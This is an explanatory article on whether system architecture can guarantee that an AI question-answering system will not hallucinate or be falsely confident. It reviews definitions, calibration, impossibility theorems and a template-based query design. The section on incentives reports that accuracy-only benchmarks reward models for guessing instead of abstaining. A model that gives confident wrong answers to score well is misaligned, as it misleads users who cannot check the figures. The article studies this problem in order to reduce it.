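# Architectural guarantees against hallucination and false confidence: what a system design can promise and how to verify it

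## What it means to guarantee that a system will not be confidently wrong

Most AI question-answering systems now use a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. These models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their sources. Most remedies aim to make hallucinations rarer. Some builders go further and promise that their system's architecture, the way its parts fit together, makes hallucination or false confidence impossible on the questions the system covers. Whether such a promise can hold depends on exactly what its terms mean.

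In *Analytics Agent Bench*, Sikaria (2026) describes how a team asked an AI agent connected to their company's data warehouse how much sales pipeline (the value of prospective deals) a conference had influenced. The agent had the definitions of all the tables it needed, which recorded who registered, who attended, which customer accounts they belonged to and which deals those accounts had. It wrote a tidy query and returned a figure 4.4 times the correct one. Everyone on the marketing team knew to count each account once, however many of its people came, and to include only people who attended and deals that started after the event. No table contained these rules, and the query broke all three.

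When a query names a column that does not exist, the database rejects it and the user sees that something went wrong. But a query that runs returns a number even if it computes the wrong thing. *TAHOE* (2026), a paper on a system that writes database queries, notes that finding such errors takes either the correct answer or a human check, and the person asking usually has neither. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) points out that a wrong figure arrives in the same format and the same confident phrasing as a right one, and that the people who most need such a system cannot read the query behind it. In Sikaria's test, the agent got 32 percent of 107 business questions right from table definitions alone. With metric definitions drawn from the analysts' past queries, it reached 83 percent, but that still left 18 questions without a right answer, and nothing showed the user which answers were wrong.

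### The parts of such a system

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to a probability. A high probability means that the token is a likely continuation of the text so far, not that the resulting statement is true.

An ordinary program, often called the harness, prepares the model's input, runs searches or database queries, and delivers the result. In the conference case, the harness gave the model the question and the table definitions, the model wrote a query in SQL (the standard language for databases), and the database ran it. Each component did its job, including the database, which correctly added up what the query specified, but the answer was still wrong.

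Many systems also use retrieval. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, in which the program cuts a set of approved documents into passages, finds the passages closest to the question and gives them to the model, which should then answer from them. A later check can compare the answer with these passages. Retrieval alone does not make the answer right, because a model can misread a good passage.

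The remaining component is abstention, an explicit refusal to answer, such as "I don't know". Wu calls it structural abstention when the system has no way to express an answer to the question, and statistical abstention when the system has produced a candidate answer but estimates that it is too likely to be wrong.

### False, unsupported and falsely confident

A hallucination is an answer stated as fact that is false, or one that the system's sources do not support. The word has both meanings because its use changed over time. It came into use in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Research on summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. The word later spread to factual errors in general, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

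*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of the difference between being true and being faithful to a source. A document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer is true but contradicts the source, whereas 2001 would have matched the source and been wrong.

Liu and colleagues conclude that we must name the reference for truth, and decide which source takes precedence when two conflict, before we can call an output a hallucination. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would count that reply as a hallucination, while one who works on general knowledge questions would not. Once the reference is fixed, each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and under their definition an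 answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false. A promise to release only supported claims is stricter than a promise not to hallucinate, because it also excludes unknown claims.

The distinction between support and truth matters for architecture because a program can compare an answer with the documents it has, but checking whether the answer is true requires a reference outside the system. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) relates this point from earlier work on definitions. Support is therefore nearly always all a builder can enforce when the system answers, though the user wants truth. A check that the conference figure came from the company's records would have let it through, because every deal in the sum was in those records.

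False confidence is a wrong answer given with a stated or implied confidence above a named level. If the level is 90 percent, a wrong answer marked "95 percent sure" is false confidence, while the same answer marked "60 percent sure" is only an error. A wrong figure given without qualification also counts, because it implies high confidence. Ordinary accuracy scores miss this difference. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the dominant style of evaluation for counting an answer as wrong without regard to whether the model expressed suitable doubt.

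Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, which excludes suitably hedged ones. There is a good case for this, since a hedged answer invites the user to check it. But a vendor could then report fewer hallucinations by adding hedges without correcting any errors. Yona and colleagues warn that if a model hedges everything equally, its hedges don't help the user tell which answers to trust.

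### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has to state which event it rules out, which questions it covers, what it assumes, and how strong it is. Safety engineers have long used much the same list. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for assurance vocabulary, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the limits on a clearly defined property and on the uncertainty, for a given duration and under stated conditions.

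*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* uses "zero hallucination" to mean a system around the model that makes hallucinations "observable, bounded, and actionable". Răduță and colleagues say plainly that the model itself can still hallucinate. Their aim is a reasonable one for engineering, but most buyers would take the title as a promise that no false answer will appear.

The covered set is the set of questions to which the guarantee applies. It must be possible to tell whether a question belongs to the set before seeing the answer. "Weekly unit sales of any listed product in any listed store" meets this requirement, but "questions the system understands" meets it only if someone can judge in advance which questions those are. Otherwise, the builder could exclude every question the system answered wrongly, and any system would satisfy the guarantee.

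A formally correct guarantee is most likely to mislead users through its assumptions. One assumption, almost always unstated, is that the system has interpreted the question as the user meant it. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, asked four current models for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose one film costs \$6 for two days and another \$6 for six days. Averaging the two daily prices gives (\$3 + \$1)/2 = \$2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives \$6/4 = \$1.50. Both readings are legitimate. All four models used the first method, two mentioned that there was a choice, and only one also gave the second figure. Over 204 such tests, the models returned both readings in only 15 to 58 percent of the cases in which they could compute both. A guarantee that the query correctly computes one reading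 of the question would hold for either figure, so it would not assure users that they got the one they meant.

A guarantee can have one of three strengths. In what follows, $C$ is the covered set and $B(q)$ is the bad event on question $q$, under the guarantee's definition of "bad".

- Certain by construction: $B(q)$ happens for no $q$ in $C$, as long as the assumptions hold.
- Bounded on average: for questions drawn at random from some population, $\Pr[B(q)] \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen error rate such as 1 percent. Conformal guarantees, which come from a threshold set on calibration data, are of this kind.
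- Observed in tests: $B$ happened $k$ times in $n$ trials.

These grades are easy to confuse in a sales document, but they differ greatly in practice. A bound of 1 percent on average allows about 100 bad answers in 10,000, and all 100 could fall on one type of question or one department. Sikaria's 83 percent belongs to the last grade because it was measured on 107 questions on one company's data. Applying it to other questions requires further argument.

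### Soundness, and the system that never answers

The cleanest formal version of the strongest grade comes from Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*. Imamura considers yes-or-no questions of the form "is $x$ in the set $A$?" and treats a system as a function $F$ whose output is Yes, No or Abstain. The internal workings do not matter. A hallucination, in this narrow sense, is an incorrect definite answer: No when $x$ is in $A$, or Yes when it is not. The system is sound if it never does this:

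$$F(x) = \text{Yes} \Rightarrow x \in A, \qquad F(x) = \text{No} \Rightarrow x \notin A.$$

A system is sound if every definite answer it gives is correct, no matter how few it gives. Under Imamura's second definition, a system covers a set of questions $D$ if it answers Yes or No to every question in $D$. A system that is sound and covers $D$ therefore answers every question in $D$ correctly.

A program that replies "I don't know" to every question is perfectly sound, because it gives no definite answers that could be wrong. It is also useless. Any builder can make a system sound by having it decline enough questions, so a buyer learns very little from a claim of soundness without also knowing the answer rate, which is the share of questions the system answers instead of declining.

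Imamura calls a question covered if it gets a definite answer, but the covered set of a commercial guarantee is usually just the set of questions to which the promise applies. A system may abstain on many or all of those questions without violating the guarantee. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions in its covered set, answers 200 and gets 198 of those right. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 99 percent, but it has correctly answered only 19.8 percent of all the questions. Yona and colleagues recommend reporting both figures for this reason. The two wrong answers also mean that the system is not sound, despite its 99 percent accuracy.

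### Calibration and discrimination

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer instead of promising that every answer is correct. This score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of the answers given at 90 percent, about 90 percent are right. In symbols,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers and does not show which individual answers are right. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine models, from Llama 3 to GPT-5.5.

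Discrimination is how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, given one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 means the correct answer always has the higher confidence.

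Neither calibration nor discrimination guarantees the other. Yona and colleagues give the example of a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a system that puts 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but a user who takes the scores at face value will trust all the wrong answers. The second system is much easier to repair, because a cut-off at 0.985 would remove every error.

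Calibration cannot rule out false confidence, though it is often proposed as the cure. If a perfectly calibrated system labels 1,000 answers 95 percent, about 950 are right and about 50 are wrong. If the guarantee counts answers labelled 90 percent or higher as confident, all 50 are cases of false confidence. Perfect calibration requires about this many errors, because far fewer would mean the labels were too low. Calibration does limit the error rate. Among answers labelled at or above a level $t$, the expected share of wrong ones is at most $1 - t$. This limit reaches zero only at a label of 100 percent, where calibration and soundness are the same thing.

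A claim of "no false confidence" must therefore mean one of two things. Either the system makes no errors at all among the answers it gives above the named level, or its probabilities are honest and some of the answers at 95 percent will be wrong. (A builder could also satisfy the first reading by never showing a confidence above the level, which is the always-abstaining system over again.)

A system with honest probabilities can in principle avoid almost all errors by withholding low-confidence answers, but the number of correct answers it loses depends on its discrimination. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25 percent of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers, or 390 of the 750 it would get right out of 1,000 questions. The loss was still about 28 percent at an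 AUROC of 0.85, and fell below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher. The published AUROCs they collected for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. These come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so a current system may do better, but its builder would have to show its AUROC.

The two promises also require different evidence to refute. One wrong answer above the level, such as the conference figure, is enough to refute the first. Refuting the second takes a large batch of answers with known outcomes, because even when a label of 95 percent is accurate, one in twenty of the answers that carry it is expected to be wrong.

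## What mathematics rules out and what it leaves possible

According to several published theorems, language models must hallucinate. Some of these theorems come from computability theory, which studies what any program could do with unlimited time and memory. Others come from statistics and concern how often a model trained on limited data must make errors. In these theorems, a hallucination is a false answer, with one exception noted below.

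### When a system must always answer

A set of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some program always finishes and answers every question in the set correctly. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that some sets are undecidable. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If a program H could always tell, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when run on its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs Yes and stopping if H outputs No. H is therefore wrong about what D does when run on its own text, so no such H can exist.

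An AI system that must answer Yes or No to every question will answer some questions in any undecidable set wrongly, a result Imamura lists only as background. If it answered them all correctly, it would be a program that decides the set, and no such program can exist. The argument doesn't depend on how the system works, so it applies equally to a neural network and a set of hand-written rules. The system must also give infinitely many wrong answers, because a programmer could fix any finite number of them with a list of corrections. For the same reason, every finite set of questions is decidable, since a program can store the answers in a table, though someone still has to find the right answers.

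*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a different result. It represents the truth as a function $f$ that gives the one correct output for each input, and it assumes $f$ is computable, meaning that some program can produce all of those outputs. A model learns from examples of $f$, and it hallucinates with respect to $f$ if, at every stage of training, it still gets at least one input wrong.

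The proof is a diagonal argument. List all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and list all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. Choose $f(s_0)$ to differ from the output of $h_0$ on $s_0$, $f(s_1)$ to differ from the output of $h_1$ on $s_1$, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong on at least one input. If each $f(s_i)$ is instead chosen to differ from the outputs of all the models $h_0$ to $h_i$ on $s_i$, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

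This construction chooses the true answers after the model is fixed, so it shows only that each model errs in some possible world. That is much weaker than showing that every model errs in ours. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world" because their formal world is part of the real one, but this does not follow for a system with a fixed job. If $f$ gives a company's weekly sales, some program computes $f$ and never hallucinates with respect to it. That program even counts as a language model under their definition, which admits any computable function from strings to strings. The theorem rules out a general learner that could learn any computable truth from examples.

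The paper notes two limits. A model may decline any number of questions, but once it answers one outside its training data, there is some formal world in which that answer is wrong. The theorem for individual models does not apply to a system that consults a database or a logic program, because such a system gets information about $f$ from a source other than training examples. Xu and colleagues consider this a potentially effective remedy and leave open how well it scales.

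### When the system may decline

A program that declines everything is sound, so the useful question about abstaining systems is how much a sound one can answer. Imamura approaches it through the idea of separation. Take two sets $A$ and $B$ with no member in common. A set $S$ separates them if it contains all of $A$ and none of $B$:

$$A \subseteq S \subseteq \mathbb{N} \setminus B.$$

Anything in neither $A$ nor $B$ may fall on either side. The pair is computably inseparable if no decidable set separates it.

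Such pairs exist even when programs can list all the members of $A$ and all the members of $B$. In a standard example, $A$ contains the programs that output 0 when they run on their own text, and $B$ contains those that output 1. Suppose a decidable set $S$ separated them, containing all of $A$ and none of $B$. Then some program D outputs 1 if its input is in $S$ and 0 if it is not. If D is in $S$, it outputs 1 on its own text, so it belongs to $B$ and cannot be in $S$. If D is not in $S$, it outputs 0 on its own text, so it belongs to $A$ and must be in $S$. Both cases are contradictions, so no such $S$ exists.

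Imamura's lemma connects this with abstention. Suppose a system $F$ outputs Yes on every member of $A$ and No on every member of $B$, and behaves in any way elsewhere, including abstaining. The set of questions on which $F$ outputs Yes contains all of $A$ and none of $B$, so it separates the pair. If $F$ is a program that always finishes, this set is also decidable, because running $F$ tests membership. An inseparable pair has no decidable separator, so no program that always finishes can answer every member of such a pair correctly, even if it may abstain on all other questions.

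Let $A$ and $B$ be an inseparable pair of sets, each of which a program can list, and let $S$ be a separator, which is necessarily undecidable. It follows that no program that always finishes can both be sound on the questions "is $x$ in $S$?" and give a definite answer for every $x$ in $A$ or $B$. Imamura proves the same for successively harder sets, so a system with access to a perfect solver for the halting problem would face a corresponding limit on some of those.

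Mathematical proof gives a natural example. If a formal theory is consistent, has axioms that a program can list, and is strong enough for Rosser's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, then the set $A of sentences it proves and the set $B$ of sentences it refutes are computably inseparable. So no program that always finishes can output Yes on every provable sentence and No on every refutable one, even if it may abstain on every sentence the theory leaves open.

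A program can search through all possible proofs in order of length and will eventually find a proof or a refutation if there is one. If a sentence has neither, the search runs forever, with no signal to stop. Imamura counts abstention only when the user sees it, so an endless search is not an abstention. A builder can impose a time limit and get a sound system that always replies, but for any limit a program can calculate in advance, some provable or refutable sentences will need longer.

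The obstacle disappears when the theory is decidable. Imamura's examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication, and the first-order theory of real closed fields, which covers the ordinary algebra of real numbers. Each has an algorithm that can answer every question in it, though the algorithm may be very slow. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which models must fail, because in the worst case any algorithm needs time growing like $2^{2^{cn}}$ with the length $n$ of the statement. A practical system for such a domain would still have to decline some questions.

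### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In the computability theorems, a question counts the same however rarely anyone asks it. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. (That truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would never fail.) But they object that an infinite set can have a tiny probability. If a random draw gives 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 an eighth and so on, it gives a number above 20 only about once in a million draws, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

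They then prove that some training method can make the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired, whatever the correct answers are. The method needs enough correct training examples, drawn from the same distribution as the questions asked in use. The proof uses a program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer from its training data and returns an empty string for any other question. With enough data, nearly every question asked in use is already stored.

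The weakness of this result, as Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge, is the amount of training data it requires. That amount grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and they show that without further assumptions no method can do much better in the worst case. An alphabet of 27 characters gives about 206 trillion strings of length ten. The result therefore counters the claim that the diagonal argument explains the hallucinations people see, but it gives no reason to expect hallucinations to be negligible in a real product.

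Suzuki and colleagues count the Rote Memorizer's empty string as a hallucination unless an empty string is an acceptable answer. If the program returned "I don't know" instead, and we counted that as abstention, it would be sound from the first example on. More data would then raise its answer rate without changing its soundness.

### Facts that occur once in the training data

A language model repeats statements from its training data, but it also produces new ones. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) work out how often the new statements must be false. Their setting is deliberately favourable to the model. All the training documents are true, each contains at most one fact, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are ones that no rule predicts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday.

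They also require the model to be calibrated, meaning that statements it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with about that probability in ordinary text. A model that predicts text well will tend to have this property, which has nothing to do with the confidence shown to a user.

The key quantity is the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is one that the training data do not contain. Nobody can observe it directly, but an estimate due to Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If many facts in a sample have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. Kalai and Vempala write this share as $\widehat{MF}$. Their simplest bound holds with probability at least 99 percent over the choice of $n$ training documents:

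$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as the world gives them, which is the missing mass. The bound assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, so the model can't tell the true ones from the false ones. The false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, since there are far more lunches that nobody ate than lunches that somebody did. Nearly all the probability that the model gives to unseen statements therefore goes to false ones.

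Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive this from a more general argument that turns generation into classification. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random, and the task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and invalid otherwise. If $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test ("is it valid?"), then

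$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them.

The proof treats the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. Each error that the model puts above the threshold adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the test's error rate, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. For valid statements below the threshold, the proof uses the calibration term $\delta$. If these statements make up, say, 10 percent of the training distribution, they add 5 points to the test's error rate. The model must then also give about 10 percent of its probability, give or take $\delta$, to statements below the threshold. Only a little of that, at most $|V|/|E|$,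 can go to valid statements, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors.

Ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small. Pretraining, the first stage, adjusts the model to predict text as well as possible. If $\delta$ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the predictions, so training would not yet have converged.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with birthdays. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. Their full theorem, which also allows for prompts and for "I don't know" in the training data, has correction terms:

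$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question occurs once with an answer, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. Assuming perfect calibration, with 100 million examples the corrections subtract about 2 percentage points from the 20 percent, which leaves a bound of 18 percent. With a million examples, the bound falls to just under 8 percent. With 10,000 examples, the corrections exceed 20 percent, so the bound gives no information. Twenty percent is therefore a fair summary for web-scale training, but the theorem proves nothing about a model trained only on a small company's records.

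Many kinds of error also fall outside these bounds. Country capitals appear often in training data, so their singleton rate is near zero. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Titles of books and articles also usually appear several times, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models that represent such facts poorly. Kalai and Vempala know of no clear statistical reason why a model must hallucinate about a document it has been given (the "unsupported" sense of the word), because a program that can check the output against the document can filter out the mistakes.

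### Why a lookup table escapes

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the idea that all language models must hallucinate. Their system has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and sums such as "3+8", and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

It escapes the bound because it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Suppose a table contains every birthday in the training data, and ordinary text always answers a question about a birthday with a date. The table declines whenever the person is missing from it, so its $\delta$ equals the missing mass, or about 20 percent in the example above. Subtracting this from the singleton rate of 20 percent leaves a bound of about zero. The table would be terrible at predicting text, but it doesn't need to do that to look up birthdays.

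Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because its false statements cannot have come from the data. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Suppose the world contains at most $K$ facts and there are $|U|$ unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Then any given unseen statement is true with probability at most $K/|U|$, which is tiny, so a model that gives it any probability is almost certainly giving probability to a falsehood. More training data do not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

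Here, as Das and Srivastava explain, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that Wikipedia does not contain, even a true one. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. That assumption fails for a calculator, because the rules of arithmetic determine which sums are right, including sums it has never computed before. It also fails for a total that a database computes from its rows.

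In research on language generation "in the limit", what is possible also depends on how much a builder can assume about a domain. An algorithm sees true examples from an unknown language, one after another, and has to produce new ones. If the language belongs to a known countable collection, the algorithm can succeed with only finitely many mistakes. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) lets the mistakes continue forever and limits only their rate. Generation then becomes possible for some collections at a given rate, but for at least one it remains impossible at every rate below 100 percent.

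### Incentives or architecture

A model can avoid hallucination by declining to answer, but models often answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth could rate it below an answer with factual errors.

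The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and only 20.8 percent wrong, because it declined to answer the other 63.2 percent. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

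The same four authors also tested a safeguard on larger models. The model answers each question twice, and the system declines to answer if the model judges its two answers inconsistent. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71 to 61 percent, but the reported scores imply that wrong answers also fell, from about 28 to 9 percent of all questions. Judged on accuracy alone, the safeguard made the system worse. To fix this, they propose stating in the question how the test scores errors and abstentions.

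Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this diagnosis. They argue that the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, continues text from statistical associations and has no access to the facts the text is about. It must always produce a continuation, and "I don't know" is just another continuation. They believe only a component outside the model that checks answers and can block them, such as their Licensing Oracle, can eliminate hallucination.

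Their claim that a transformer cannot decline without outside help is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini, which declined 63 percent of the questions. But another result from the same test supports their practical conclusion. When the question included a statement that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5 percent of the time and its wrong answers rose to 76.7 percent. A builder cannot guarantee an abstention rate that one added instruction can change this much. A rule in the surrounding program does not change with the wording of the question, although it is only as reliable as the check it applies.

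The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Kalai and colleagues' example of a system without hallucinations, a database and a calculator, is an architectural solution that doesn't depend on incentives. The apparent disagreement over the word "inevitable" is mostly about which system is meant. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the research, said in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* in November 2026 that they "are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". Both can be right, because Vempala's reason applies to a model that reproduces the distribution of its training text, and a system that abstains often enough no longer does that.

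### A narrow, decidable covered set

The system in the earlier example covers the weekly unit sales of any listed product in any listed store. With 2,000 products, 50 stores and ten years of weekly records, the covered set has 52 million questions. The set is finite, so undecidability cannot arise. The diagonal argument does not apply either, because the sales figures are fixed before anyone writes the program. The statistical bounds concern facts that the available data do not determine, but the sales records determine every answer. None of these theorems rules out a system that is sound on the whole set and answers every question in it.

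These results do restrict how the program can be built. The figure must come from the records or from a calculation on them. If the language model writes the figure itself, it is again producing statements it has not seen, so the same reasons to expect errors apply. The program also needs a reliable test of whether a question belongs to the set it can answer, so that it can decline the rest. Finally, the records must be correct, because the program will return a wrong entry every time it looks that entry up.

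The theorems do not cover the step that turns the user's words into a formal question. Imamura's system receives "is $x$ in $A$?" in an exact encoding. Kalai and colleagues set aside questions that depend on unstated context, such as one about "phones" from a user who means landlines. The agent in the conference example made its error at this step, although the correct figure was computable.

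## Systems that can answer only a fixed set of questions

A language model is good at working out what someone is asking, but it can invent the answer. Wu proposes an architecture that uses the model only to interpret the question. The architecture's central rule, the perimeter invariant, is that a component that can make things up may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. People prepare the answerable questions in advance, and the system declines everything else.

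The rule splits the system into two parts. The shell interprets the user's words, asks for missing details and phrases the reply, and it may contain a language model. The kernel must not contain one. It decides whether the details form a question the system can answer and turns that question into a database query. Before running the query, the system states the question it is about to answer in plain language, and the user has to confirm it.

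Wu divides the work among four roles:

- The interpreter reads the user's message and records what it settles, such as a product or a date. It must leave gaps empty instead of inventing values to fill them.
- The elicitor chooses what to ask the user next. A bad choice wastes a turn, but the user can see it.
- The grounder decides whether the recorded details amount to a question the system can answer. It must always return either a question or an explicit failure, never an approximation.
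- The compiler turns the question into a query. The same question must always give the same query.

The shell contains the interpreter and the elicitor, and the kernel contains the grounder and the compiler. Wu keeps language models out of the grounder because a model that can output "no match" can also output a match where there is none, and the rest of the program could not distinguish that false match from a real one.

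The program follows the same steps after each message. If the recorded details conflict, the elicitor points this out. If they form an answerable question, the system restates it and runs the query once the user agrees. If something is missing and the conversation is making progress, the elicitor prompts the user for it. Otherwise, the system offers the closest questions it can answer.

### From a message to a query

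Wu led the development of such a system at Apple, for sales staff who needed figures on products, stock and stores. It could answer only questions built from a few thousand templates, which are sentences with gaps for particular types of detail, such as "What are the [product family] sales by [store class] in [city]?" For each template, someone who knew the data had to record which table to use, which column each gap referred to and how to add up the rows.

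In one of Wu's examples, a user asks which stores sold ten or fewer units of the Phone 11 on 19 September 2023 and had more than five in stock. (Wu invented the names and figures.) The program picks out the model, the date, the two measures and the two limits, and finds a template that takes these types of detail. Once the user has confirmed the restated question, the compiler fills in the template's table and columns. In simplified form, the query is:

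```
SELECT store, SUM(units_sold)
FROM daily_store_sales
WHERE model = 'Phone 11' AND day = '2023-09-19'
GROUP BY store
HAVING SUM(units_sold) <= 10 AND SUM(units_in_stock) > 5
```

The database takes the rows for that phone and day, adds them up for each store, and keeps the stores that meet both limits. No language model writes any part of the query or does any of the arithmetic.

Many users type less than this. If a user types only "sales", the system asks for more details. If the user then adds phones, premium-tier stores and the city of Riverton, the system asks whether the question is "What are the phone sales by premium-tier store in Riverton?" It chooses which detail to ask for by using past conversations to predict what people usually want next. If the prediction is wrong, the user gets an irrelevant question, but not a wrong figure.

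Another user asks for sales across premium-tier and standard authorized stores in Riverton. A store can belong to both classes, so adding their sales can count some phones twice. Suppose premium-tier stores sold 3,000 phones, standard authorized stores sold 4,000, and stores in both classes account for 1,000 of each figure. Adding the two figures gives 7,000, while counting each store once gives 6,000. The system has no template that combines the classes, so it asks the user to pick one instead of adding them.

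A language model given the same request would write a query that runs, and the user would see 6,000 or 7,000 with no sign that the model had made a choice. Wu argues that the request has no correct answer. That seems too strong, since many users would accept 6,000 if the system explained how it got there. A system limited to fixed questions could give that answer only after someone wrote a template for it.

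### Four guarantees and their exceptions

Wu claims four guarantees for this design:

1. No generative component produced any figure that the system returned.
2. Anyone can reconstruct the query behind an answer from the confirmed question, without a log of what a model did.
3. Failures are visible, because the only remaining failure is to decline a question that the system could in principle have answered.
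4. Users have read the question, in terms they can judge, before they see the value.

Wu also lists what the design does not guarantee. Users may agree to a restated question without reading it carefully, and a template may be wrong. The design also does not guarantee how many questions the system can answer.

A wrong template can cause serious, repeated errors even when most of these guarantees hold. Suppose a template for weekly stock adds up the daily stock levels. A store that has 20 phones on its shelves all week will appear to have 140. The figure will be wrong every week until someone notices, even though the database computed it, anyone can reconstruct the query, and the user confirmed the right question.

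A system that answers only a fixed set of questions can still return wrong figures that look right, either because a template is bad or because the user carelessly confirms a misunderstanding. But the design limits the sources of error to the templates, the data and misunderstandings that the user confirmed. People can inspect all three, and correcting a template corrects it for everyone. By contrast, a language model that writes a new query each time may answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next.

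The confirmation helps only if the restated question includes everything that affects the answer. Wu notes that in financial reporting a figure depends on the accounting basis, and a confirmation that leaves it out gives false assurance. Likewise, in the film rental example, a user who confirms "What is the average rental price per day?" has not chosen between \$2.00 and \$1.50, because the question fits both calculations.

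Wu's system did not always ask for confirmation either. In another example, a user types "phone sales in Riverton" without giving a date and immediately gets a total of 5,100 for 27 January 2024. The reply includes the date, so an attentive user can spot a misunderstanding, but only after seeing the figure.

In the last step, the shell phrases the reply. A language model that writes the whole sentence could turn 5,100 into 5,010, so the guarantee about figures holds only if the program inserts the value itself. For this step, Wu's system mostly filled in a sentence built from the confirmed question.

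### Two years of use, then a replacement

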